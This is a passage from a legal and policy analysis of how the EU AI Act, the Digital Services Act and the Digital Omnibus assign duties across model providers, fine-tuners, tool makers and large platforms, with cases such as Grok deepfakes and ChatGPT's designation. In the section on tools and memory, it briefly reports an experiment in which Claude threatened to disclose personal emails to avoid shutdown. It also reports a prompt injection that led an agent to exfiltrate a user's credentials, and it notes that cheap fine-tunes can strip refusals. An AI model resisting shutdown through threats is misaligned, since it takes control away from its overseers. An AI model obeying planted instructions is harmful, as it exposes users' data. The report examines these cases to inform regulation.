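The AI Office could get around this by giving the same set of CVs to every systemic-risk model and comparing the answers. Kim and colleagues did this for 20 models with 1,800 pairs of CVs and job descriptions, which is well within a regulator's means. To estimate the harm, the Office would also need to know which employers use which model. The Act allows the Office to make such a comparison but doesn't require it to.

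## What if the risk arises after the model leaves its provider?

Most people use a model inside a product that another company built. That company may have trained the model further, connected it to other software or put it to a use the provider never tested.

Suppose the developer in the recruitment example has a model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 12.5 trillion tokens. By the formula for dense models, the training took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the threshold, so the developer has all the duties in Article 55. The software firm trains the model further on the firm's own data, gives it tools and a memory, and sells it as a recruitment tool. Later, the developer publishes the model's parameters, also called weights, for anyone to download and alter.

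### Fine-tuning and the one-third rule

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. The software firm might use 10,000 CVs that experienced recruiters have scored. It could train the model on the developer's servers or train its own copy.

The Act recognises that modifying a model can produce a new one, but it doesn't specify when the company modifying it becomes a provider. In its guidelines, the European Commission considers a modifier to be a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its "indicative criterion" is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

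For the developer's model, a third is 10^25 FLOP. If each CV comes to 1,000 tokens and the firm trains on the whole set three times, that makes 30 million tokens:

6 × (400 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^6) = 7.2 × 10^19 FLOP

| Change to the model | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Share of the one-third threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions, tools or memory | None | 0 | 0% |
| 10,000 CVs, three times over | 30 million | 7.2 × 10^19 | 0.0007% |
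| A large specialist library | 10 billion | 2.4 × 10^22 | 0.24% |
| Enough text to reach the threshold | About 4.2 trillion | 10^25 | 100% |

At the chip speed the Commission assumes, the CVs would take one H100 chip about 40 hours. Reaching the threshold would take 5.6 million chip-hours.

Compute is a reasonable guide to how much a model has learnt, but a poor guide to how far its behaviour has changed. A model needs an enormous amount of text to learn chemistry, but far less training to learn to refuse questions about nerve agents. Undoing the refusals also takes far less training, because the chemistry is still in the parameters. Someone could replace the 10,000 CVs with 10,000 examples of complying with requests and use the same 7.2 × 10^19 FLOP. The firm could also introduce a bias by accident if the recruiters whose scores it used preferred younger applicants.

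The guidelines could cover such changes, because their basic test includes a significant change in systemic risk. Removing a model's refusals could well be one, however little compute it takes. But the European Commission's FAQ is less flexible. It says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original model's training compute. A company below that level has little reason to expect to be treated as a provider.

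In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission wrote that "currently few modifications may meet the criterion". It called the rule "primarily forward-looking" because companies may use more compute for modifications in future. There were already many models to modify. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP, the Commission's indicative level for a general-purpose model.

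A company that modifies a systemic-risk model enough to become the provider of the modified version must notify the Commission and take on the Article 55 duties for that version. Its documentation only has to cover the modification and the new training data.

The rule also gives an odd result when a modifier can't find out or estimate the compute used to train the original model. The threshold is then a third of 10^25 FLOP, about 3.3 × 10^24. If the modifier used 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify the developer's model, it would become a provider, even though it wouldn't if it knew the original figure.

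Another gap concerns models just below the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose a company takes a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 2 × 10^24. The total of 1.1 × 10^25 should trigger the presumption of high-impact capabilities. But the company added less than a third of the original compute, so under the indicative criterion it isn't the provider of the modified model, and the original provider had no part in the change. It is unclear who would notify the Commission.

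Responsibility for modifications below the one-third threshold seems to stay with the original provider. The Commission places duties on those who make larger modifications because, it argues, the original provider can't reasonably foresee how these will change the systemic risk. This implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones.

That is a fair expectation when the firm fine-tunes the model on the developer's servers. The developer can inspect the training data, test the result and close the account. The Commission leaves open whether the developer would then count as the modifier, since control over the weights may be an important factor. If the firm has its own copy of the model, the developer can't make these checks or cut off access, and may never learn about the fine-tuning.

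### Tools and memory

The software firm next connects the model to its clients' email and applicant databases, and lets it keep notes on earlier applicants. The model can now reject people, write to them and draw on past decisions, but its parameters haven't changed. If a model consists of its parameters and architecture, as Sun and colleagues propose, only the system has changed. The one-third rule doesn't apply, even though the product can do more.

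Tools can change a model's risk considerably. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic gave its Claude model a broad goal and access to a simulated company's emails. Claude read that managers planned to shut it down, and threatened to disclose personal information it had found in the emails unless they cancelled the plan. It could make this threat only because it had access to the emails. In another case, attackers hid instructions in a website, and these led Google's Antigravity agent to collect a user's login details and code and send them out.

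The software firm is responsible for the recruitment tool as a whole because recruitment is a high-risk use. If the firm instead sold an agent that booked business trips, with the same model and email access, it would probably have no comparable duty to manage the risks.

The employer may decide which mailboxes the agent can read and whether it can send messages without approval. Gardhouse and colleagues find that deployers' only duties for keeping a high-risk system performing properly are logging and monitoring. They call this concerning because the deployer may be best able to control an agent in use.

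The companies that make the tools have even fewer duties. An email connector is not a general-purpose model and is usually not an AI system, so its maker is usually not a provider of either. The main rule that applies to the maker is Article 25(4), which covers suppliers to high-risk systems. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, requires the system provider and its suppliers of models, tools and other components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs.

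Free and open-source tools are exempt. The software firm would need an agreement with a company that sells it an email connector, but not with a volunteer who publishes one for free, even if both connectors had the same security flaw. The travel agent would need neither agreement. The AI Office may draft model contract terms for tool suppliers, but using them would be voluntary.

If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can see the requests sent to the model and the tool calls it makes, subject to the customer's privacy terms, and can block the customer. But the developer can't see whether the email reached the right applicant or whether a recruiter checked the decision first.

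### What the software firm gets to know

To build a recruitment tool that treats people fairly, the firm needs to know the weaknesses of the model inside it. Article 53(1)(b), as published on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, gives it a right to some of this information. Model providers must give companies that intend to build AI systems on the model enough information to have a "good understanding" of its capabilities and limitations and to comply with their own duties under the Act. Providers must also keep the information up to date.

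According to the European Commission, providers have to supply this documentation without waiting for a request. It includes:

- the model's intended tasks and the provider's policy on acceptable use;
- its architecture, parameters, and types and formats of input and output;
- the instructions, infrastructure and tools needed to integrate it;
- the type and origin of the data for training, testing and validation, and how the provider selected it.

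A firm could have all of this and still not know whether the model scores older applicants lower. The results of the provider's own evaluations go in separate documents, which the AI Office can request. A known bias is surely a "limitation", so the provider ought to disclose it. But the provider may protect its trade secrets, and it can't disclose a bias it never looked for. Gardhouse and colleagues add that the provider could report good performance across many tasks with only "high-level caveats". They think the Act gives the firm few ways to demand more detail, although it can complain to the AI Office.

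The right is also limited to companies that build AI systems, so the supermarket chain that uses the tool has to rely on what the software firm passes on.

Article 25 adds a second route to information, for companies that turn somebody else's system into a high-risk one. Suppose the supermarket uses a general office chatbot to rank its applicants instead of buying a recruitment tool. It has changed the chatbot's intended purpose, so it becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on all of a provider's duties. A company also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

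The chatbot's maker then stops being the provider of that particular system, but has to help the supermarket comply. The Digital Omnibus spelt out what this can include:

- enough technical documentation to check that the system complies;
- its known limitations and the ways in which it fails;
- targeted technical access, for example for testing.

However, the maker owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The supermarket would then have all the duties but no right to the maker's help. The Council's 2022 draft had a similar loophole, which let providers avoid their duties by prohibiting high-risk uses. The loophole here is less serious because the supermarket remains responsible, but the supermarket may be unable to do what the law requires.

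The opt-out doesn't apply to the written agreements under Article 25(4), which also cover models. So the software firm should be able to get an agreement from the model's developer, though a small firm may not be able to negotiate much of its content with a large AI company. Article 25 is part of the high-risk rules, so it won't apply to recruitment tools until December 2027.

Some developers may try to avoid the Act by keeping their models out of the EU. If a developer has clearly excluded the EU market but the software firm builds the model into a product for EU customers, the European Commission treats the firm as the model's provider. If the model was trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the firm would presumably have to assess its systemic risks, even though it had no part in the training.

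### Weights that anyone can download

Providers of free and open-source models don't normally have to write the technical documentation for the authorities or the information for downstream providers. This exemption doesn't cover systemic-risk models, so a provider that publishes the weights of such a model keeps every duty it had before.

Once a model leaves its provider, the provider loses most of its means of carrying out its duties. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that anyone who steals a model's weights can bypass the safeguards and redistribute the model in an unsafe form. People who download the weights legally can do the same. The provider can't see their requests or close their accounts, so it depends on others to report misuse.

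The developer can forbid dangerous uses in its licence. The Commission says that even a free and open-source licence may contain proportionate safety terms. Such terms could influence a software firm with a reputation to protect, but they are unlikely to influence someone trying to make a nerve agent.

Suppose a company downloads a model's weights, removes its refusals with a small fine-tune and sells access to the result. The fine-tune uses far less than a third of the original compute, so under the Commission's criterion the company isn't the provider of a new model. It may be the provider of an AI system, but that role carries few duties unless the system has a high-risk or prohibited use.

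A hobbyist who posts an altered version for free is probably even further outside the Act. Placing a model on the market means supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity". A business's free release can meet that condition, but one that a person makes in their spare time generally wouldn't.

Article 25(4) is also hard to apply to downloaded models. Its exemption for free and open-source tools doesn't cover general-purpose models, so a firm that builds a high-risk system on downloaded weights still needs a written agreement with the model's developer, who may not know that the firm exists. A detailed licence could perhaps count as the agreement, but it couldn't provide help with a particular product.

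In practice, the provider's main chance to prevent harm is before it publishes the weights. The Code requires safeguards that suit the way a provider releases its model, so refusals that someone can remove in an afternoon shouldn't count for much. The provider ought to test the model with those refusals removed, and not publish it if that version is too dangerous. This can work for abilities that testers know how to look for, but it can't account for uses, tools or training methods that people invent a year later.

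### Fixed artefacts and many hands

Gardhouse and colleagues trace these difficulties to two features of the Act, which they think AI agents make much worse.

The Act regulates separate models and systems, which one paper calls artefacts. Its duties depend mostly on intended use for a high-risk system and mostly on training compute for a systemic-risk model. But an agent's risks depend on where it works, which tools it has and what it has permission to do. These can all change after release without changing the intended use or the compute. As a result, in the paper's words, "heightened risks are not met with heightened regulatory obligations".

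Anthropic's vending machine experiment, described in the previous section, is a good example. The same setup did much worse once the customers and the setting changed, and the researchers couldn't have anticipated all the ways people would trick the agent.

The other feature is the division of responsibility among several companies, known as the "many-hands problem". The model's developer understands the model but not the recruitment process. The software firm knows its tool but not how the developer trained the model or how each employer sets up the tool. The employer knows its applicants but little about the technology. Each can carry out its duties reasonably well while nobody has a full view of the risk.

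The Act addresses this risk by making companies pass information down the chain. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because an employer that has to supervise an agent also needs the technical means to monitor and override it, which documents don't provide. They also warn that responsibility can end up with whoever is least able to exercise it, citing American software companies that shifted risk management onto their customers.

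Timing adds to the problem because authorities receive much of their information before a product goes on sale and in periodic reports afterwards. A report can be correct when the developer writes it but omit what an agent does six months later with tools that didn't yet exist.

Their criticism of the Act's focus on artefacts is strongest where the Act decides who has duties. The travel agent's maker and the company that removes a model's refusals have few duties, however great the danger, because of how the Act and the guidelines classify them. The criticism is less convincing for duties that a provider already has, because under the Code providers must consider how people might misuse the model inside larger systems and keep monitoring it after release. Gardhouse and colleagues themselves call this framework "comparatively comprehensive and adaptive", although they expect it to work better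 for single harmful requests than for agents that go wrong gradually over a long task.

### Would more duties downstream be better?

There is a good case for leaving most of the work with the original provider. By training its model not to reproduce personal data, the provider can do the work once for every firm that uses the model. Otherwise, hundreds of firms have to build overlapping filters, and some will do it badly. Gardhouse and colleagues accept this argument for several kinds of risk.

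The burden on small firms is also a serious objection to a lower threshold. If any fine-tuning made a company the provider of a systemic-risk model, the software firm would have to produce a safety framework and a Model Report, and get external evaluations of at least four risks, including nerve agents, after 40 hours of fine-tuning on one chip. Most such firms would stop adapting models. Their tools might then get worse, since a model fine-tuned on good local data can be more accurate and less biased than the original. The European Commission says it set a high threshold so that the "vast majority of developers" could build on existing models without an excessive burden.

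A threshold set at a fixed amount of compute would also have favoured small models over large ones. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on the 10,000 CVs takes a hundredth of the compute that the 400-billion-parameter model needs. The Commission treats the two roughly equally by setting the threshold as a share of each model's original training compute.

These are convincing reasons not to give every fine-tuner the full set of duties. But they don't justify treating a company that deliberately removes a model's safeguards the same as one that improves the model's Finnish. Both fall far below the one-third compute threshold, and neither has to tell the developer or the AI Office what it has done. Leaving the work to the original provider also makes sense only if that provider can still act, and it mostly can't once it has published the weights.

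### Who is responsible when something goes wrong?

| What happens | Who has a duty under the Act | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A customer uses the model for hacking through the developer's servers | The developer | It has to notice the misuse |
| The fine-tuned recruitment tool rejects older applicants | The software firm, from December 2027; the developer must supply information | The firm may be unable to correct a bias that comes from the original model |
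| The supermarket ranks applicants with an office chatbot | The supermarket, from December 2027 | The chatbot's maker may have opted out of helping |
| A travel agent follows hidden instructions in a website and leaks customers' data | The developer, if the weakness in its model amounts to a systemic risk | Nobody has to assess this combination of model, tools and permissions |
| A company sells an open model without its refusals | The developer, for what it should have foreseen | The seller probably isn't the provider of a model, and the developer can't stop it |
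| A hobbyist posts the same altered model for free | The developer, for what it should have foreseen | The hobbyist probably has no duties at all |

Other laws apply in several of these cases. Data protection law covers the leaked data, for instance, and criminal law covers the hacking. But under the AI Act, only the first three cases have a responsible party that can still do something about the product, and two of those depend on rules that don't yet apply. In the other three, the Act relies mainly on the developer anticipating the problem before release. If the developer did a reasonable assessment and the danger came from an unforeseen tool or technique, it may have met all its duties, and no one else was required to look for the danger.

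## Which harms fall under the high-risk rules or the Digital Services Act?

Providers of systemic-risk models aren't the only companies that have to look for harm. The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, and the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online services to assess their effects on society. Each set of rules has a different trigger:

| Rules | Trigger | Who assesses the risk |
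|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Chapter V | The model's capabilities, presumed high above 10^25 FLOP | The model's provider |
| AI Act, high-risk rules | The system's intended use | The system's provider and some deployers |
| Digital Services Act | At least 45 million average monthly users in the EU | The platform or search engine |

The triggers work independently. A recruitment tool is high-risk even if it runs on a small, old model and has only ten customers. A chatbot on a social network with 100 million users comes under the DSA however weak its model. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP triggers the duties in Article 55 before anyone has used it.

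### Articles 9 and 27: the tool and the employer

Article 9 requires the software firm in the recruitment example to manage its tool's risks for as long as the tool is on the market. The firm has to:

- identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when employers use the tool as intended;
- estimate those risks, including under reasonably foreseeable misuse;
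- take account of what it learns from monitoring the tool after sale;
- adopt targeted measures, so that the remaining risk is acceptable.

The firm also has to test the tool against measures and thresholds it set beforehand. For example, it might decide that the average scores of equally qualified applicants over and under 50 may differ by no more than two points out of 100. If the tests show a gap of five points, the firm has to do more work on the tool.

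This duty is more concrete than anything the Code of Practice requires for discrimination, and the firm can't avoid it by arguing that the bias isn't specific to advanced models. But the firm sets its own threshold, and the duty might not cover bias that comes from the model.

Article 27 requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups of people this will affect and what harm they might suffer. It must also describe who will supervise the system and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It then sends the results to the market surveillance authority.

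Article 27 doesn't apply to most private employers. It covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A city council that hired clerks with the recruitment tool would need an assessment, but the supermarket chain wouldn't. The chain would normally still have to do a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR, because the tool profiles applicants in a way that seriously affects them.

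Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, the high-risk duties for recruitment tools start in December 2027. A tool already on the market at that point comes under them only once its design changes significantly. Until then, its developer can keep selling identical copies to new customers. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design doesn't change.

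Replacing the language model inside the tool would probably count as a significant change. Firms do this often, so the exemption may not last long for most products, but it gives firms that want to avoid the duties a reason to keep an old model in service.

The Omnibus adds Article 4a, which lets providers and deployers use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. Testers usually need to know which applicants belong to an ethnic minority to find out whether a tool disadvantages them, and data protection law restricts the use of such information. Article 4a covers models as well as systems, so the developer of the model behind the recruitment tools could run such tests now, but the article expressly creates no obligation to test models.

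### Articles 34 and 35: the largest platforms

The threshold of 45 million users is about a tenth of the EU's population. By the end of August 2026, the Commission had designated 28 very large platforms and search engines, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*.

The DSA doesn't define systemic risk. Article 34 instead lists four groups of risk that these services have to assess:

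- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, such as privacy, non-discrimination, children's rights, and freedom of expression, including media pluralism;
- negative effects on public debate, elections and public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious harm to people's physical or mental well-being.

A service must assess these risks at least once a year and before it launches any function likely to have a critical impact on them. It must consider how its algorithms, moderation, advertising and use of data contribute to the risks, and how people might misuse the service. Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it has found. For instance, it could redesign a feature, change its recommendation algorithm or label deepfakes. An outside auditor checks the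 work every year.

The DSA's systemic-risk duties apply whether or not a risk is specific to advanced models or affects the Union market. They can therefore cover hallucinations, which may fall outside the AI Act's definition of systemic risk because newer models make fewer false statements. A platform whose chatbot gives the wrong polling date has to consider the effect on the election even if last year's chatbot was worse. Hacker and colleagues argue that the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the more recent AI Act, and they are right about harms of this kind.

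Article 40 of the DSA also lets vetted researchers request a service's data to study systemic risks, while Chapter V of the AI Act gives them no equivalent right. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy organisation, is using Article 40 to investigate whether Google's AI summaries harm media pluralism by taking clicks away from news sites.

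The drawback is the sharp threshold. Roblox, a games platform, estimated its EU audience at 46.6 million a month, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. If it lost 4% of those users and stayed below the threshold for a year, the Commission could withdraw the designation, even though the remaining 44.7 million people would face the same risks as before.

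### Models inside platforms

Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, the DSA's risk management rules apply to AI models and systems to the extent that they are embedded in a very large platform or search engine. Regulators should then presume that the company has fulfilled the corresponding duties in the AI Act, unless significant systemic risks that the DSA doesn't cover emerge and are identified in the model.

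The presumption is meant to spare companies from assessing the same risk twice. But it appears in a recital, which can't remove a legal duty, and Article 55 makes no exception for platforms. The presumption can therefore only guide how the AI Office applies that article.

The word "corresponding" narrows the presumption further. The DSA has a counterpart to the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but no close counterpart to the duties to carry out adversarial testing and to protect the model from theft. A platform's annual risk report is also unlikely to include signs that a model can copy itself. The exception for risks the DSA doesn't cover is somewhat circular, since a provider that relies on the presumption has less reason to run the tests that might reveal such a risk.

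According to the Omnibus recitals, the DSA's assessment, mitigation and audit duties are the "first point of entry" for AI systems in these services, and the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

The Omnibus also rewrote Article 75, on who supervises AI systems. The AI Office already had powers over a system if the same provider had made both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. Those powers are now exclusive and extend to companies in the same group, except for:

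- AI related to products under EU product-safety law;
- AI for critical infrastructure;
- certain systems from police forces, border authorities and financial institutions;
- AI for the administration of justice.

The AI Office also has exclusive competence over any AI system that is, or forms part of, a very large platform or search engine, regardless of who made the model. These exceptions don't apply to such systems. If LinkedIn, a designated platform, built a hiring tool into its service, the AI Office would supervise LinkedIn as the tool's provider. Employers using the tool would still deal with their national authorities, because the AI Office's competence covers deployers only if they belong to the provider's group. A national authority that suspected a breach by LinkedIn could ask the Office to act, and the Office would have four months to say whether it would.

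The Commission therefore enforces both laws against the largest services, which should make it easier to notice a risk that falls between them. But according to the recitals in the EU's amending text, authorities may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If officials found signs in a platform's DSA risk report that its chatbot broke a prohibition in the AI Act, the AI Office would probably have to request the same documents again before relying on them.

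### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, making it the first AI chatbot with such a status. The announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, also designated Reddit and Roblox as very large online platforms.

The Commission reasoned that ChatGPT responds to prompts "including by searching the web", which makes it a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. OpenAI had reported an average of about 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU over the six months to March 2026, more than three times the threshold. The company has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, so as of December 2026 the DSA doesn't yet require it to have assessed ChatGPT's systemic risks.

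It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the assessment has to cover. The figure of 159.1 million counts only people who use the search function, and many conversations never involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the designation doesn't appear to separate the different functions. They see a case for treating the chat function as one of the search engine's "related systems", which Article 34 also covers. They add that even if that argument fails, the assessment can examine how OpenAI designs and trains the model, since this affects which information and sources users see.

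The wider reading seems more sensible. Search and chat share one text box and one model, and a user may not know beforehand whether an answer will involve a search. On the narrow reading, OpenAI would have to assess the risk that ChatGPT finds a false claim about a candidate on the web, but perhaps not the risk that it invents one.

The designation also makes Recital 118 much more important. OpenAI could now argue that the AI Office should presume its models comply with part of Article 55 when they run inside ChatGPT. It would gain little from this, because it has signed the Code of Practice and also sells its models to other companies. The presumption wouldn't cover those companies' products unless they were very large services too. By contrast, Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine*, a legal commentary, describes the DSA duties as a parallel set that doesn't fit neatly with the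 AI Act, so companies will have to work out where the two overlap and where they may conflict.

### Grok on X

Grok, xAI's chatbot, has been part of Elon Musk's social network X since 2024, and X has been a very large platform under the DSA since April 2023.

On 31 December 2025, Musk shared an image of himself in a bikini that Grok had generated. Users then began asking Grok to undress real women and children in photographs, and it posted the results on X, which didn't restrict the feature until 8 January. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites the *New York Times* and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, for an estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites the group's estimate that at least 23,000 images depicted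 children.

Hacker and colleagues call this a nearly perfect example of the risk of integrating a model into a platform. A standalone image generator could have made the same pictures, but X also gave users an audience for them.

The harm fits several of the risk categories in Article 34, including illegal content, gender-based violence and the protection of minors, but X apparently never assessed it. Vergnolle studied X's three annual risk reports and found that none mentioned Grok as a potential risk. One report covered child sexual abuse material in general. In it, X called this a "highly adversarial area" but classed its spread as a "low risk item" because it considered its controls adequate.

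Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it. X could argue that Grok is a separate product, but Vergnolle's conclusion is convincing at least for the version that replied to posts on X. If the Commission agrees, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that ChatGPT's chat function is unrelated to its search function.

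The Commission opened a formal investigation in late January 2026. According to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026), it is examining two main questions about Grok:

- whether X properly assessed and mitigated the risks of illegal content, gender-based violence and serious harm to people's well-being;
- whether X sent the Commission a special risk assessment of Grok's functions before launching them.

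The Commission also extended an investigation of X, opened in December 2023, to cover the platform's switch to a recommendation algorithm based on Grok. HuffPost Greece reports in *Νέα έρευνα της Κομισιόν για το X και το Grok* that the Commission can demand information, inspect premises and order interim measures. It can end the case by finding a breach or by accepting commitments from X. Fines under the DSA can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

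Vergnolle still treated the investigation as open on 3 December 2026, more than ten months after it began. The investigation is separate from the €120 million fine the Commission imposed on X in December 2025 over its blue checkmarks, advertising transparency and researchers' access to data. In July 2026 the EU accepted X's proposed remedies in that older case, according to Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026).

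The AI Act was little help in January. Image editing isn't on its list of high-risk uses. xAI had signed the Code's safety chapter, but the Code doesn't list sexualised images as a specified systemic risk, and the AI Office couldn't enforce the duties for general-purpose models until August.

The Digital Omnibus introduced a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. A provider breaks it by offering a system for that purpose. A provider also breaks it by offering a system without reasonable and adequate safeguards if anyone can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it without significant technical changes. Under the recitals, safeguards should match the state of the art and may include refusal training, filters and abuse detection.

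Breaches of the ban can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover (The Brussels Times, 2026). On the day the ban took effect, the Commission used the DSA to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they were keeping "nudification" apps off their services. The Commission's guidelines on the ban are still in draft and open for comment until 8 January 2027.

The rule on adults' images applies only to images that show intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. A realistic picture that puts a real woman in a bikini, like many that users requested from Grok, generally falls outside it. The DSA would still require a large platform to consider such pictures as a form of gender-based violence, even if each one were legal.

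The ban on using such systems applies to deployers, and the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting privately. A teenager who uses one at home to make a fake nude image of a classmate therefore doesn't seem to break the AI Act, though he may well be committing a crime.

Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new ban on nudification apps or should have enforced its existing rules. Those rules were probably enough for Grok on X, because the DSA required X to assess the feature before launching it, and X evidently didn't. But the DSA doesn't require such an assessment from a nudification app with 50,000 users, which the ban also covers.

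### Five harms under three sets of rules

The table applies the rules to five harms and shows which company must assess each one and from what date. The model duties have applied since August 2025, but for models already on the market by then, they apply from August 2027. The entries for these duties assume that the provider follows the Code.

| Harm | Provider of a systemic-risk model | Provider or deployer of the AI system | Very large platform or search engine | What remains uncovered |
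|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring | Must consider it; full assessment only if it finds the risk systemic | Provider from 2 December 2027; public employers also do an Article 27 assessment | Must assess it now if the tool is part of the service | Tools already on the market, until their design changes; the combined effect of many tools |
| False election information from a chatbot | Must assess deliberate manipulation; must consider threats to democracy | Provider from 2 December 2027, but only if the system is meant to influence votes | X and Google Search now; ChatGPT from January 2027 | Mistakes by smaller chatbots or those without web search |
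| Sexualised deepfakes | Must consider them; full assessment only if it finds the risk systemic | Banned since 2 December 2026, so the provider needs safeguards | Must assess them now | Images without nudity on smaller services; private users, except under criminal law |
| Emotional dependence on a companion chatbot | Must consider mental health; full assessment only if it finds the risk systemic | Usually nobody | ChatGPT from January 2027, if its chat function counts | Most companion apps, especially on less advanced models |
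| Job losses | May consider them as a threat to economic security | Provider from 2 December 2027, but only for tools that help choose whom to dismiss | Probably nobody | Almost all of the harm |

The high-risk rules will provide the most direct protection against biased hiring once they apply. They also let equality bodies obtain a provider's documentation through the market surveillance authority. A public body with the test results might be able to tell whether a tool treats older people worse, which an applicant usually can't find out.

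False election information falls mainly under the DSA. A chatbot that gives the wrong polling date isn't high-risk, because it isn't intended to influence the vote. The error is usually an accident, so it also isn't the "strategic distortion" that the Code's definition of harmful manipulation requires. The DSA covers effects on elections whatever their cause, including accidents. But its duty to assess those effects applies only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so the operator of a chatbot with 30 million would have no duty to check for the same error.

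The DSA explicitly mentions mental well-being, but it may not cover companion apps that can cause emotional dependence. An app in which each person talks privately to a character may be neither a search engine nor a platform, since a platform makes its users' content available to the public. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not for its private messaging. An app like Character.AI, where users can publish their characters for others, is more likely to count as a platform, but it would still need 45 million users in the EU to be designated.

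The AI Act bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. A chatbot that pleads with users not to leave might fall under this ban, but one that is just warm and always available probably wouldn't. A companion chatbot would be high-risk if it recognised emotions from the user's voice or face, but not if it only read text.

Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have also had to tell users that they are dealing with AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). This protects people from being deceived, but someone who downloads a companion app already knows it is AI. In the four-week trial described earlier, attachment grew with a warmer AI, even though participants presumably knew what they were talking to.

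The high-risk rules cover an AI tool that a company uses to decide which ten of its 100 translators to dismiss, but not a language model that replaces all 100. The DSA doesn't mention employment, though its reference to media pluralism could cover some job losses in journalism. If AI summaries in search results take so many readers from news sites that the sites lay off journalists, the search engine's provider should at least consider the effect on the media.

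### Do the rules fill each other's gaps?

The three regimes arguably work as a set. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk didn't have to cover everything, because a widespread harm from an ordinary model can fall under the high-risk rules if the system is used in certain ways, or under the DSA if the service is large enough. The drafters of the Code relied on this argument when they shortened the list of specified risks. The DSA has also been enforced. Fines under it had reached €870 million by the end of August 2026, including €550 million against the online marketplace AliExpress, according to Search Engine Journal.

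The opposing view is that each set of rules leaves some harms to another set, which may not cover them. In the recruitment example, the model's developer can decide that discrimination isn't a systemic risk and belongs under the high-risk rules. The software firm can say that the bias comes from the model and that the firm can't reasonably correct it. The supermarket has no duty under Article 27 to assess the impact on applicants' fundamental rights. The applicants would be worse off even if all three were right about their own duties.

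Recital 118 is open to the same objection, because it relaxes duties on the model in the expectation that the platform will assess the risk. X didn't do so for Grok. Nothing suggests that X relied on the recital, but the case shows that a platform may fail to assess a risk even when the DSA requires it to. Vergnolle adds that if the Commission can't secure meaningful consequences over child sexual abuse material, which is clearly illegal, it will struggle with more contested risks such as disinformation and addictive design.

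More overlap between the rules wouldn't necessarily help. Hacker and colleagues report that critics already worry about conflicting and duplicate risk assessments. Sexualised deepfakes on a large platform now come under the ban, the DSA and possibly the model rules. An ordinary companion app, however, may need no assessment.

The complementary view is largely right for sexualised deepfakes and for false election information on very large services. In both cases, the harm is visible in what the product shows people, and one company has the duty and the means to change it. For biased hiring, the view depends on rules that will not apply for another year and that exempt many existing tools.

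Job losses are a weaker example of a gap than companion chatbots. Governments already have unemployment insurance, retraining and labour law to deal with job losses, and a model provider couldn't predict its effect on employment very well even if the law required it to. No comparable institution looks after people who are growing dependent on a chatbot, and the companies that could measure this dependence from their own usage data mostly have no duty to do so.

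## How has the AI Office used its powers?

Model providers do most of the work that Chapter V requires, and the AI Office is the main outside check on it. The Office has been able to enforce the chapter's duties only since 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply, so there are four months of enforcement to judge.

Article 88 gives the enforcement powers to the European Commission alone, which exercises them through the Office. Later articles set out what it can do:

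| Article | Power | When it can use it |
|---|---|---|
| 89 | Monitor providers and receive complaints from downstream providers | At any time |
| 90 | Act on a qualified alert from the scientific panel | When the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions for a systemic-risk model |
| 91 | Request documents and information | To check whether a provider complies |
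| 92 | Evaluate a model, with access that can extend to source code | When the documents aren't enough, or to investigate systemic risks at Union level |
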